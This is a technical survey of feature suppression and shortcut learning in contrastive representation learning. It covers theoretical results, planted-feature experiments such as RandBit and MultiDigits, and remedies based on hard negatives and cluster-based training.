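Theorem 5.4 of Xue and colleagues shows that a larger embedding does not always help. It now assumes that there are so many irrelevant features that each training image almost certainly has one that no other image shares, and that augmentation adds random noise to the class and fluffiness features but leaves the irrelevant ones intact. Under these assumptions, the smallest-weight encoder gives the class feature zero weight at any embedding size.

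The encoder can identify every training image by its background, and the two views of an image agree on it perfectly. Any weight on the class makes the two views differ slightly, which raises the loss. The 15-bit result roughly fits this account, since 15 bits give 32,768 values, about one for every two of the 60,000 training digits. It also fits the earlier InfoNCE calculation, in which an encoder that reads 15 bits has almost no loss left to remove, so the experiment doesn't favour either explanation.

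Xue and colleagues' theorem shows that any disturbance of the class feature, however small, is enough to remove it at the exact minimum of the loss, whereas Jing and colleagues found that a weight shrinks to zero only if augmentation changes the data more than images differ from one another. The theorem's stronger conclusion depends on the backgrounds being unique. A tiny disturbance raises the loss only slightly, so a training run of ordinary length might never remove the class feature. The theorem gives no estimate of how long removal would take.

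*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares methods that match the embeddings of two views with methods that reconstruct an image from an altered copy. It shows that both need augmentations at least minimally aligned with the irrelevant features, even as the sample grows without limit. Supervised learning has no such requirement. When the irrelevant features are large, matching embeddings needs less alignment than reconstruction does.

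### Features learned early and lost later

An encoder can lose features that it learned early in training. Xue and colleagues show this for class collapse, using the supervised version of their loss. The training loss is lowest only when all training dogs share one embedding, but some encoders that minimise it still separate new fluffy dogs from new smooth ones almost perfectly (Theorem 4.3). The loss-minimising encoder with the smallest weights merges the new fluffy and smooth dogs as well (Theorem 4.4).

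Gradient descent still learns fluffiness at first if fluffiness has a non-zero average μ₂ over the data and 1 + μ₂² exceeds φ₁² (Theorem 4.5). At the start, the weights grow fastest along the direction in which the class averages are largest. Dogs and cats have the same non-zero average fluffiness, so this direction includes fluffiness even though fluffiness does not help tell them apart. Once the encoder has a weight on fluffiness, it also separates fluffy animals from smooth ones.

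The proof covers only this early stage, and Xue and colleagues saw the later loss of fluffiness only in experiments. In one, they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 using 20 broad class labels and tested how well a linear readout could recover the 100 fine categories. That accuracy rose for about 200 epochs (passes through the data), reaching around 80% for some categories, and then fell to a low value, while accuracy on the broad classes did not fall.

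They also study a joint loss, with weight β on the supervised loss and 1 − β on the unsupervised one. Theorem 6.1 gives conditions under which the smallest-weight encoder for the joint loss keeps both the class and fluffiness, although the supervised loss alone would drop fluffiness and the unsupervised loss alone would drop the class. Without noise, the class still lowers the loss by 1 because it is constant within both kinds of positive pair, while every feature that varies within a class now lowers it by only (1 − β)², which is 0.25 at β = 0.5. The encoder therefore gives the class a place first and fills the remaining places with other features by variance, as before.

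The labels therefore help the model learn the feature they label, but they don't help it learn fluffiness when the backgrounds compete with it. The theorem's conditions already make fluffiness strong enough to be learned under the unsupervised loss. In the experiments, the joint loss helped a lot when only one of the two faults was present, but little when both were.

| Data | Readout accuracy on | Supervised | Unsupervised | Joint |
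|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Fine categories | 26.1% | – | 41.4% |
| MNIST RandBit | Digits | – | 61.2% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-100 RandBit | Fine categories | 28.1% | 34.1% | 35.7% |
| CIFAR-100 RandBit | Broad classes | 61.1% | 52.3% | 63.9% |

### How one learned feature slows the others

Features can also interfere with each other even when the encoder has the capacity to represent all of them. *Feature Dropout* (Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a linear model in which each of K features has its own part of the input and its own output. For each feature, the two views of an image are correlated along one true direction, with a correlation αₖ that differs between features. Training adjusts a weight vector θₖ for each feature, and the encoder has learned the feature when θₖ points along the true direction. The features affect each other only through an InfoNCE-type loss on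 the sum of their similarities.

Tamkin and colleagues prove a theorem that compares two gradient steps from the same weights, one of which uses views with extra noise on one feature. The noise lowers that feature's correlation between views. After the noisy step, every other feature is on average better aligned with its true direction than after the step without the extra noise. The theorem assumes that the encoder has partly learned the noisy feature, that it has not yet learned the others well, and that the weights are small. It covers only a single step, so they rely on simulations for whole training runs. In these simulations, adding noise to the dominant features part-way through training made the encoder learn the weak ones considerably faster and did little harm to the dominant ones. They also ran experiments with altered views of images and sound.

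The interference arises because the loss puts less weight on comparisons that the encoder already gets right. Suppose an encoder has fully learned one attribute and barely learned a second, independent one. At a low temperature, only collisions on the first attribute, meaning negatives that share its value with the anchor, still strengthen the second. InfoNCE gives k collisions a combined weight of k/(k + 1), while the triplet loss gives each random negative full weight if it collides and zero weight otherwise. The table gives the average weight of the comparisons that still strengthen the second attribute.

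| Already learned | Triplet loss, one random negative | InfoNCE, 9 negatives | InfoNCE, 1,023 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| Colour (10 values) | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| A 15-bit code | 0.00003 | 0.0001 | 0.015 |

Learning colour therefore slows the learning of shape about tenfold under the triplet loss, but hardly at all under InfoNCE with a large batch, where about a hundred negatives share the anchor's colour. Learning a code that is nearly unique to each image slows the learning of all other features under both losses. The watermarks in the *Zero-Flow Encoders* experiment are such a code, and the loss fell much more slowly without them.

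The gradients of the two losses also shrink differently within a single comparison. For vectors of length 1, a triplet loss with margin 1 applies its full gradient until the positive's similarity to the anchor exceeds the negative's by 0.5, and then the gradient is zero. At that gap, the gradient of InfoNCE with one negative at τ = 0.1 has dropped to about 1% of its initial strength, but it never reaches zero.

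Zeng measured fading during training, but compared the triplet loss with the pair loss, which the paper calls contrastive loss. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, 38% of triplets still had a non-zero loss, compared with 65% of pairs. The triplet loss had a larger average gradient (0.27 against 0.12) and took 43 epochs to fall by 90%, compared with 27 for the pair loss. Zeng concludes that the triplet loss concentrates on hard examples for longer.

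The 65% includes positive pairs, which made up half of the sample and have a non-zero loss unless their two embeddings coincide exactly. If nearly all positives counted as active, only about 30% of the negatives did, a smaller share than the 38% of triplets. The results table also refers to epoch 100, although training ran for 50 epochs. The study contains no planted shortcut, so it doesn't show that either loss gives the model more opportunity to learn a second feature.

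### Rare features and exceptions to a shortcut

The linear models don't cover networks whose neurons can specialise. *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning Under Imbalanced Data* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses InfoNCE training for a simplified transformer with one attention layer followed by one layer of neurons. Each input contains a few of d possible features, and some features occur more often than others.

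Training goes through three stages. First, all neurons grow along feature directions, faster for more frequent features, while the parts that respond to noise shrink. Next, a few neurons that happened to start well aligned with a single feature specialise in it. Finally, the weights settle, and the bounds on a feature's final weight are proportional to its frequency.

The guaranteed number of specialised neurons falls much faster. Up to a constant, at least a fraction d^(−r²) of the neurons specialise in each feature, where d is the number of features and r is the frequency of the most common feature divided by that of the rarest. With 100 features of equal frequency, this bound is one neuron in a hundred. If the most common feature is twice as frequent as the rarest, it is one in a hundred million. Real networks may do far better than this lower bound, but the proof guarantees little about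 rare features in networks of ordinary size.

All the features in this analysis are real properties of the data that a later task might need, and the encoder still represents the rare ones, but more weakly. The analysis therefore explains how a feature's frequency affects how strongly it is learned, and it applies to shortcuts only when a spurious feature is more common than the wanted one. Liao and colleagues also show that temporarily switching off the neurons with the smallest weights during training strengthens rare features. On a version of CIFAR-100 whose largest class had 100 times as many images as its smallest, this raised accuracy from 47% to 55% and narrowed the gap between common and rare classes from 7.1 to 4.4 points. On a similarly unbalanced CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by 7 points but the gap hardly changed, so better treatment of rare classes doesn't explain that gain.

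The clearest proof that training prefers a spurious feature concerns supervised classification. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) train a two-layer network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step on a small random batch. Each input consists of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers are equal (the XOR function), so neither predicts the label alone. The third number is a shortcut that equals the label except in a fraction λ of examples.

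The weights on the shortcut grow exponentially from the start. The weights on XOR begin to grow at a similar rate, but their initial push is only about 1/√d as large. Once the shortcut classifies most examples correctly, those examples contribute little to the gradient, and the XOR weights nearly stop growing. If λ shrinks fast enough as d grows, the network is almost always right where the shortcut holds and almost always wrong where it fails, even after enough training that it would have learned XOR without the shortcut.

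In simulations with a fixed share of exceptions, however, the network could learn XOR later, in neurons separate from those that used the shortcut, while keeping the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar estimate the delay for a single idealised neuron, measured in training steps multiplied by the learning rate. If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, their formula gives about 13 when 10% of examples are exceptions, 59 at 1% and 400 at 0.1%.

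Collisions resemble these exceptions because a contrastive shortcut fails on them. If the resemblance holds, an encoder trained on ten-colour drawings should learn shape after a delay, and one trained on images with unique watermarks should learn little besides the watermarks. Nobody has proved this for a contrastive loss.

### From linear models to deep networks

Xue and colleagues prove their suppression theorems for the encoder with the smallest weights and leave open whether gradient descent finds it. Simon and colleagues largely answer this for features without noise. If augmentation changes nothing, the spectral loss of a linear encoder equals their simplified Barlow Twins loss up to a constant, so training from small weights should indeed pick the features with the largest variance. But they derive the path from arbitrary small weights only informally, and their argument doesn't cover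 large starting weights.

Deeper networks may favour a different kind of simple solution. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, study networks in which every layer multiplies each input coordinate by its own weight. When the starting weights are small, these networks tend towards solutions that use few coordinates, which do not necessarily have the smallest sum of squares. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) considers networks with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs. It cites a proof that training reaches the smallest-norm solution when the inputs are exactly orthogonal, and a counterexample with three data points when they are not. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, instead define simplicity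 by the length of a description, and find that more data can rule out trivial shortcuts. The ReLU and compression results concern supervised learning.

Simon and colleagues' theory extends to infinitely wide networks, which behave like linear models on fixed features. In the ResNet-50 experiments, predictions based on the network's initial features were poor. Predictions based on its final features captured a little over half of the space the embeddings spanned, but those features are available only after training.

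The linear models also define an easy feature as one with large variance in the input. This definition works for colour, which a linear function of the pixels can measure, but it works badly for shape, because a linear function can't generally tell a circle from a square when both can appear anywhere in the image. A network must first learn to detect shape, and none of these contrastive models describes how long that takes compared with learning colour. Simon and colleagues counted the dimensions that deep encoders gained at each step but did not identify what they represented, so their experiments do not show that the early steps correspond to shortcuts.

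## Experiments with planted competing features

Researchers plant a competing feature in the training data to test whether a deep network trained on images learns one feature at the expense of another, which theory for linear encoders does not settle. They choose how easy the planted feature is to detect and how much information it carries, train an encoder, and measure how well a linear readout recovers both the planted feature and the original content. If only the planted feature changes between training runs, it must be the cause of any systematic drop in how well the content is recovered.

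The cause could still be trivial, for instance if the planted feature covers up the content. Training a network with labels on the same images checks for this, because the network can reach high accuracy only if the content is still visible. An untrained network is again the baseline.

### Digits and random bits added to images

Chen and colleagues built three datasets with planted competing features in 2021. For DigitOnImageNet, they added one handwritten MNIST digit to each ImageNet photograph at nine fixed positions before cropping and recolouring the views. They controlled how much information the digits carried by limiting the number of different digit images. A single digit image shared by all photographs gives no information about which photograph a view came from, while 1,024 digit images carry up to ten bits.

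As the number of digit images grew, the digit could be read out of SimCLR's representation more accurately, and the object in the photograph much less accurately. A ResNet-50 trained on the same images with object labels lost hardly any accuracy, so the digits had not hidden the objects. The rise in digit accuracy is weaker evidence than the fall in object accuracy, because Chen and colleagues tested with all the MNIST digits, and most of those were new to an encoder trained with only a few.

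The planted feature in RandBit is even easier. For each image, Chen and colleagues drew a random integer and added each of its binary digits as an extra channel with the same value at every pixel. Augmentation did not change these channels, so the two views always shared the integer. On MNIST, a few added bits sharply reduced how accurately the handwritten digit could be read from the representation. On CIFAR-10, the encoder ignored the photograph completely before the number of added bits reached 15. Results were similar on ImageNet, with other contrastive losses, and with momentum contrast, which keeps embeddings from earlier batches as extra negatives. In preliminary runs, BYOL, which uses no negatives, also showed suppression.

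The binary coding does not seem to matter much, since Xue and colleagues found suppression on MNIST by adding a single channel that held the whole integer.

The added bits harmed a variational autoencoder of the same size much less. It compresses an image into a short code and learns to rebuild the image from that code. The random bits contain no information about a handwritten digit's strokes, so the network still has to encode the digit to rebuild its pixels. A contrastive encoder only has to recognise which two views belong together, and the bits are enough for that. The autoencoder result also shows that a network can learn the digit with the extra channels present.

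### Why larger batches did not help

Changing the batch size made little difference on either dataset. Chen and colleagues attribute this to saturation. As calculated earlier, offsetting each extra bit requires doubling the batch. Their batches on CIFAR-10 without added bits ranged from 128 to 1,024 images, an eightfold increase that would offset only three bits.

The temperature imposes another limit, which no batch size can lift. At τ = 0.2, the value Chen and colleagues chose for InfoNCE when comparing losses, a collision counts e⁵, or about 148, times as much as a negative with similarity 0. Once collisions are rarer than one in 148, the other negatives dominate the loss, and a larger batch adds both kinds in the same proportion. Suppose an encoder reads b bits and gives each code an orthogonal vector. Using the average number of collisions, the most it can still gain from further features,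 however large the batch, is

$$\log\left(1 + 2^{-b}\,(e^{1/\tau} - 1)\right)$$

For ten bits at τ = 0.2, this is 0.134. The gain is already 0.087 with a batch of 128 images and 0.126 with a batch of 1,024, so going from 1,024 images to infinitely many would hardly increase the incentive to learn the photograph.

For five bits, the limit is 1.7, which is a substantial incentive. If the readout already falls at five bits, saturation is not enough to explain it, and slow learning of the harder feature is a more likely cause. According to the formula, lowering the temperature should help. In the CIFAR-10 experiments it helped only slightly, and it also reduced accuracy when there were no added bits.

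### A large digit beside a small one

In MultiDigits, both competing features are handwritten digits, and they differ only in size. Chen and colleagues placed two digits at random on a 112 × 112 pixel canvas. One was always 20 pixels wide, while the other ranged from 20 to 80. They trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR, using random cropping and resizing as the augmentation, then took a linear readout from images showing one digit alone. The table gives the readout of the 20-pixel digit.

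| Width of the other digit | Trained with labels | SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.1% | 97.8% | 98.7% | 16.5% |
| 40 | 99.2% | 96.2% | 98.3% | 16.6% |
| 50 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 87.5% | 16.6% |
| 60 | 99.1% | 88.5% | 24.9% | 16.6% |
| 70 | 99.1% | 74.5% | 19.8% | 16.9% |
| 80 | 99.0% | 39.9% | 20.3% | 16.5% |

At τ = 0.2, the readout accuracy for the small digit ends less than four percentage points above that of an untrained network. Accuracy for the other digit never drops below 97.7% at either temperature. Although a large digit can overlap a small one on the canvas, overlap does not explain the fall, because the network trained with labels still reaches 99.0%.

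The large digit is also easier by an independent measure, since an untrained network classifies an 80-pixel digit with 29.0% accuracy. The large digit's class carries only about 3.3 bits, so many images in a batch of 1,024 would share it. But the two views also share the exact handwriting. MNIST has 60,000 training digits, so an encoder that recognises the individual digit image can use nearly 16 bits and gains little from encoding the small digit.

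Crowding alone has little effect on the readout. When Chen and colleagues placed up to eight digits of equal size at random on the canvas, the readout stayed at about 99%, and with sixteen it was still 96.4%. But these results do not show that the encoder can learn several competing features, because whatever recognises one 20-pixel digit also recognises the others. The first row of the table has the same limitation. Cropping and resizing magnify the digits by varying amounts, so what the encoder learns from a 40-pixel digit may carry over to a 20-pixel one. If so, the steep fall between 40 and 60 pixels is partly due to the loss of this carry-over, and suppression may begin earlier than the readout suggests.

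### Lower loss and worse readout

If an easy feature nearly solves the training task, a lower loss does not necessarily mean a better representation. Robinson and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 33 encoders trained on the Trifeature drawings and 7 trained on STL-digits, a dataset of object photographs partly covered by nine copies of an MNIST digit. All were ResNet-18 networks trained with SimCLR, and they differed in temperature or in how strongly training favoured hard negatives. For Trifeature, the researchers removed the augmentations that alter colour, so that colour remained an invariant.

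Across encoders, a lower InfoNCE loss was correlated with lower readout errors on colour and the MNIST digit, but with higher errors on shape, texture and the object in the photograph. In STL-digits, some encoders had a worse readout of the object after training than before. An untrained network retains some information about everything in the image, and here training removed part of it.

The correlations are weaker evidence about the loss itself than the planted-bit experiments are. Robinson and colleagues computed every encoder's loss at τ = 0.5, whatever its training temperature, to make the losses comparable. An encoder trained at 0.5 had thus minimised the loss used to rank it, while one trained at 0.05 had minimised a different loss. High temperatures also favour colour over shape, so the correlation may partly reflect the effect of temperature. With seven encoders, a correlation must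 exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The correlations between shape readout and loss describe only the encoders that training produced, and good shape readout does not require a higher loss. With a batch of 512 drawings and τ = 0.5, the idealised calculation used earlier for ten-valued attributes gives a loss of about 5.4 for an encoder that encodes only colour and 4.9 for one that encodes all three attributes. The best possible encoder on these drawings has a low loss and encodes all three.

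### Numbers added to images and captions

Contrastive training can also pair different kinds of data, such as an image and its caption. In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) planted a six-digit number in such pairs, laying MNIST digits across the top of the image and appending the same number to the caption as text. Matching the two by number requires the image encoder to recognize handwritten digits and the caption encoder to recognize the number as text. The handwriting varied at random, so no particular set of pixels identified a pair.

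The experiments used two models, CLIP and VSE++, both trained with the InfoNCE loss. CLIP had been pretrained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web and was fine-tuned for five epochs. VSE++, a smaller model, was trained for 30 epochs, and at most its image network was pretrained. The datasets were Flickr30k, with 31,000 images, and MS-COCO, with 123,287. Each image had five captions.

Bleeker and colleagues measured retrieval instead of using a linear readout. They ranked captions by their similarity to each image, and images by their similarity to each caption. For each direction, they recorded the percentage of queries with a correct match in first place, in the top five and in the top ten. They then added the six percentages, for a maximum score of 600.

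When every image had its own number, both models scored perfectly on test pairs that also carried numbers. On ordinary test pairs, VSE++ fell from 409 to 3.4 on Flickr30k and from 364 to 0.7 on MS-COCO, about what random ranking would score on the usual test sets of 1,000 and 5,000 images. CLIP fell from 544 to 436 on Flickr30k and from 448 to 149 on MS-COCO, both below its scores before fine-tuning.

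Two controls rule out simpler explanations. When Bleeker and colleagues put the numbers only in the images or only in the captions, CLIP's score did not drop, and VSE++ lost a little only when the numbers were in the captions. The digits therefore hide little of the content. CLIP's score also did not change when all pairs had the same number, so the absence of digits at test time does not by itself impair the model. When they instead drew each pair's number at random from a range, performance on ordinary pairs fell as they widened the range step by step up to 13 bits.

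When retrieval collapses, the content no longer determines which embeddings are similar. A linear readout might still recover much of that content from the fine-tuned CLIP's embeddings. Bleeker and colleagues describe the original features as suppressed, which is a stronger conclusion than retrieval scores can support.

They also prove a theorem about images with several captions, assuming that contrastive training produces minimal representations, which hold only what the image shares with one caption. If one caption mentions that a car is red and another mentions the street, such a representation will lack one of these details. The fault in the experiments was more severe, because VSE++ failed to use even the content that all five captions share.

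### Two partial remedies

Bleeker and colleagues tried two changes to training while keeping the unique numbers in the data. The first, latent target decoding, adds a second task in which the model must use its caption embedding to predict the embedding that Sentence-BERT, a separate language model, gives the same caption. A caption embedding that contains only the number would not be enough for this prediction. The second, implicit feature modification, comes from Robinson and colleagues. It makes each comparison harder by subtracting a small amount ε from the positive's similarity to the anchor and adding ε to each negative's similarity. Training then averages this harder loss with the ordinary one.

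The table shows retrieval scores on ordinary pairs. Bleeker and colleagues ran separate baselines for the two remedies. Where the baseline scores differ, the table gives both, with the one for latent target decoding first.

| Model and data | Trained without numbers | With numbers | With numbers, latent target decoding | With numbers, implicit feature modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 544 | 436 / 437 | 464 | 495 |
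| CLIP, MS-COCO | 448 / 447 | 149 / 159 | 223 | 236 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409 | 3.4 / 2.9 | 275 | 3.2 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 364 / 363 | 0.7 / 0.6 | 71 | 0.7 |

Latent target decoding helped in all four cases, recovering two thirds of the lost performance for VSE++ on Flickr30k but only about a quarter or less in the other three. It depends on another model that already represents the meaning of captions, and it acts directly only on the caption encoder. The image encoder benefits indirectly, because it has to match caption embeddings that contain more than the planted number.

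Implicit feature modification recovered about half of the performance CLIP lost on Flickr30k and a quarter on MS-COCO, but it did not help VSE++. The modification may have been too small, since Bleeker and colleagues tried ε from 0.05 to 1 and report 0.05 as the best value for VSE++. If the planted number alone gives the positive a similarity near 1 and the negatives near 0, an ε of 0.05 shrinks the gap only from 1 to 0.9, and the number still solves the task easily. CLIP starts with many other useful features, so even a small modification may help preserve them.

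### Later tests and natural features

Researchers still use planted features in 2025 and 2026, mostly to evaluate new methods, and the recent tests don't replicate the original experiments. *SynCo* (2026) uses Trifeature to study what two inputs reveal together. It trains on 800 of the 1,000 combinations of shape, texture and colour and tests on the other 200. Robinson and colleagues split their 100,000 drawings at random, with 100 drawings of each combination, so practically every test combination also occurred in training. Their readouts therefore don't show whether an encoder recognises a shape in an unfamiliar combination.

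*Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025) uses images that combine an MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, always pairing 0 with a car and 1 with a truck. To find out which half a model has learned, the paper randomises one half at a time while training a classifier. Giving the model the digit as additional information during training appeared to make it rely on the digit even more, and accuracy dropped when the digit was random. This agrees with the older results, although the paper concerns self-supervised learning more broadly.

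*Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares SimCLR with a new loss on simulated data designed to cause suppression, and reports better results for the new loss. The paper counts a chosen feature as suppressed when no linear function of the embedding reproduces it exactly. Most encoders would suppress something by this standard, so the size of the error matters more than whether a feature counts as suppressed.

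*Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), a study of audio embeddings, points out that both Chen and colleagues and Robinson and colleagues established suppression by manipulating the inputs. The manipulation allows a causal conclusion, but it also makes the planted features unusually clean. The RandBit integer is identical in both views, while a natural background changes with every crop. The integer is also independent of the image's content, whereas grass in the background is correlated with species if most dogs in the collection stand on grass. An encoder that relied on grass would then still carry some information about the species, so the readout of species would fall less than the readout of digits did in RandBit.

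Chen and colleagues acknowledge that many of their images are not fully realistic, and that competing features are very hard to control in large collections of real photographs. MultiDigits probably comes closest to a natural case, because ordinary photographs often contain both a large object and a small one, and neither digit is an artificial mark added to identify the image.

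## Experiments that change the negatives in a batch

A planted feature suppresses others because it separates the anchor from its negatives, which it can't do when all the negatives share it with the anchor. Researchers can therefore change what an encoder learns by changing the negatives in a batch, without altering the images or the network.

### How a shared feature loses its use

Write v for the anchor's embedding, v_p for the positive's and v_i for the i-th negative's. Ignoring the rescaling to length 1, a gradient step on InfoNCE moves the anchor in the direction

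$$\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_i p_i\,(v_p - v_i), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{e^{s_p/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

Each negative contributes its difference from the positive, v_p − v_i, weighted by p_i. Suppose one block of the embedding holds colour and another holds a faint trace of shape. If the anchor and positive are red, the colour blocks cancel for a red negative, so it moves only the shape block. A blue negative moves both blocks, but its weight is tiny once the encoder separates colours well. At τ = 0.1, it has about 1/22,000 of the weight of a red negative if the two colours have orthogonal embeddings.

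In a batch of only red drawings, every comparison therefore strengthens shape or texture rather than colour. The encoder must already respond at least slightly to shape, as it normally does with random starting weights. If it gave all red drawings exactly the same embedding, the differences between the embeddings would be zero and so would the gradient.

When the dominant feature has no labels, the similarities between the encoder's own embeddings can replace them. Negatives close to the anchor tend to share the features the encoder currently represents, so giving them more weight should make the encoder learn other features.

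### Two ways to favour hard negatives

*FaceNet* chooses negatives by semi-hard mining. Most of its batches held about 1,800 photographs, with about 40 of each selected person and random other faces as extra negatives. Every pair of photographs of the same person is used as an anchor and a positive. For each pair, *FaceNet* searches the batch for a photograph of someone else that is farther from the anchor than the positive is, but by less than the margin of 0.2 in squared distance.

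Schroff and colleagues searched within the batch because searching the whole training set was infeasible, and because mislabelled and poor photographs would dominate the hardest cases there. *Deep Metric Learning via Facility Location* (2016) points out that batches this large are hard to fit in GPU memory.

They also found that always choosing the hardest negative could make the encoder map every face to the same point early in training. The loss formula suggests why. If the negative is closer to the anchor than the positive is, the triplet's loss is greater than the margin m, and mapping every face to one point lowers it to m. A semi-hard triplet has a loss below m, so that would raise it.

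Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, adapted the idea to training without labels. They kept the ordinary random batch and reweighted its negatives. A negative with similarity s to the anchor gets an extra weight proportional to e^(βs/τ). The parameter β sets how strongly the weighting favors hard negatives, and β = 0 leaves the weights equal. Among the negatives, this has the same effect as dividing the temperature by 1 + β.

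A second adjustment allows for negatives that belong to the anchor's own class. If π is the assumed probability that a random negative does, the method replaces the sum over K negatives in InfoNCE with

$$\frac{K}{1-\pi}\left[\frac{\sum_i e^{(1+\beta)s_i/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{\beta s_i/\tau}} - \pi\, e^{s_p/\tau}\right]$$

The fraction is the reweighted average over the batch. The term after it estimates how much same-class examples contribute to that average, using the positive, the only available example of the class. The user has to estimate π from labelled data or tune it. The change takes about two lines of code and doesn't affect how batches are sampled.

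### Sweeps of temperature and hardness

In 2021, Robinson and colleagues varied either τ or β to test whether harder comparisons change which features an encoder learns. They trained 33 encoders on the Trifeature drawings, with batches of 512, and used these encoders to measure the correlations between loss and readout.

With easy comparisons (high τ or low β), the encoders represented colour well but shape and texture badly. With hard comparisons (low τ or high β), they represented shape and texture better and colour worse. Texture was always easier to read out than shape. On the STL-digits images, harder comparisons likewise made the photographed object easier to read out and the digit harder.

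The weights on the negatives explain the gain for shape and texture. About a tenth of the 1,022 negatives in such a batch share the anchor's colour. If the encoder encodes only colour and gives different colours orthogonal vectors, these same-colour negatives receive 23% of the total repulsion at τ = 1, 45% at τ = 0.5 and 94% at τ = 0.2. Lowering the temperature thus resembles training on batches of a single colour. Setting β to 1 at τ = 0.5 also raises their share, from 45% to 86%, if the extra weights are treated as constants.

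The decline in colour is harder to explain, because the minimum of the loss doesn't account for it on these drawings. Robinson and colleagues cite Proposition 2, which says that an encoder trained on comparisons where colour is constant discards colour. But the hard negatives change as the encoder changes. If it dropped colour and kept shape and texture, its hardest negatives would become the drawings that differ from the anchor only in colour, about nine in a batch of this size. At a low temperature, learning colour again would then cut the loss from about 2.4 to 0.7. Something in the course of training must therefore cause the decline. Robinson and colleagues also show that the colour readout is particularly noisy during training, so small declines deserve little weight.

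Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024) did not find the same trade-off in *Learning the Unlearned*. They trained SimCLR with ResNet-18 on Trifeature at three temperatures. Colour readout accuracy was 100% at all three, while shape accuracy was 66% at τ = 0.1, 81% at τ = 0.25 and 44% at τ = 0.5, so the lowest temperature, the hardest setting, was not the best for shape. On photographs of faces, the lowest temperature gave the best readout of all three attributes they tested. Their temperatures may not have been low enough to reduce colour accuracy, but the results suggest that one feature can improve without another getting worse.

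### Negatives that share the wanted feature

The mechanism that removes colour as a shortcut acts the same way on features the task needs. If the task is to recognise dogs and the anchor is a dog, another dog among the negatives is a false negative. Hard-negative methods and very low temperatures both push it away from the anchor more strongly.

Suppose a tenth of random negatives belong to the anchor's class and have similarity 0.5 to the anchor, while the rest have similarity 0. At τ = 0.5, these false negatives receive 23% of the repulsion with β = 0, 45% with β = 1 and 69% with β = 2. These shares grow as the encoder gets better at recognising the class.

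Robinson, Chuang and colleagues found that raising β did not always improve the readout of object classes. When they used labels to choose true members of the class as positives, accuracy rose with β and then levelled off. The labels gave the method a better estimate of what same-class examples contribute to the average, without removing any negatives from the batch. This supports the view that high β does harm because of false negatives, though choosing positives by class also gives the encoder direct information about the class.

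On STL10, a set of object photographs, combining hard weighting with the correction for same-class negatives gave the best readout. Either adjustment alone improved on SimCLR, but by less. Gradually lowering β to 0 during training made the result less sensitive to the starting value of β.

The correction needs a definition of the class. On Trifeature, it could treat drawings of the same shape or of the same colour as false negatives, and the choice would decide which feature it protects. The encoder's similarities alone are not enough to make that choice, so researchers who have labels for a shortcut can instead select negatives by attribute.

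### Training a new encoder within each cluster

Zhang and colleagues accept that a new set of negatives may cost the encoder its old features, and keep the old encoder as well. Their method works as follows:

1. Train an encoder with ordinary random negatives and compute the embeddings of all training images.
2. Sort the embeddings into K clusters with K-means, which groups vectors around K average points.
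3. Train a new encoder from scratch, filling each batch from one cluster, so that every anchor has negatives from its own cluster only.
4. Cluster the new embeddings too. In the next stage, fill each batch with images that share their cluster in all earlier stages.
5. After the last stage, join the embeddings from all the encoders into one long vector.

The main experiments used three stages of 200 epochs and K = 5, so the last encoder trained within at most 25 groups. More stages or clusters make the groups smaller, but each group must still contain enough examples to fill a batch.

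With ten colours and only five clusters, colour still varies within at least some clusters. If the first encoder sorts drawings purely by colour, each cluster might contain two colours. With many negatives and a low temperature, colour alone then lowers the loss by log 2, or about 0.7, in a batch from one cluster, compared with 2.3 in a mixed batch. Shape could still lower the loss by 2.3, much more than colour could.

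Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. CIFAR-MNIST adds a random handwritten digit to each CIFAR-10 photograph as a fourth channel. They resampled CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, to more than 40,000 images in which black hair, smiling and gender were independent. The table gives linear readout accuracy for SimCLR, then for the staged method built on it.

| Feature | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.25 | τ = 0.5 |
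|---|---|---|---|
| Trifeature, shape | 66% → 100% | 81% → 92% | 44% → 75% |
| Trifeature, texture | 91% → 100% | 99% → 100% | 92% → 99% |
| Trifeature, colour | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| CIFAR-MNIST, photograph | 29% → 83% | 10% → 87% | 10% → 87% |
| CIFAR-MNIST, digit | 98% → 98% | 99% → 99% | 99% → 99% |
| CelebA, black hair | 84% → 85% | 58% → 73% | 57% → 69% |
| CelebA, smiling | 75% → 79% | 63% → 65% | 63% → 66% |
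| CelebA, gender | 94% → 95% | 72% → 87% | 71% → 86% |

The final vector is three times as long as SimCLR's and comes from three encoders. Zhang and colleagues do not report a control that joins three ordinarily trained encoders, so part of the gain on CelebA could come from the extra size. Size is a much less plausible explanation for the result on CIFAR photographs. SimCLR's readout was at chance for two of the three temperatures, and joining several encoders that each carry almost no information about the photograph would be unlikely to reach 87%.

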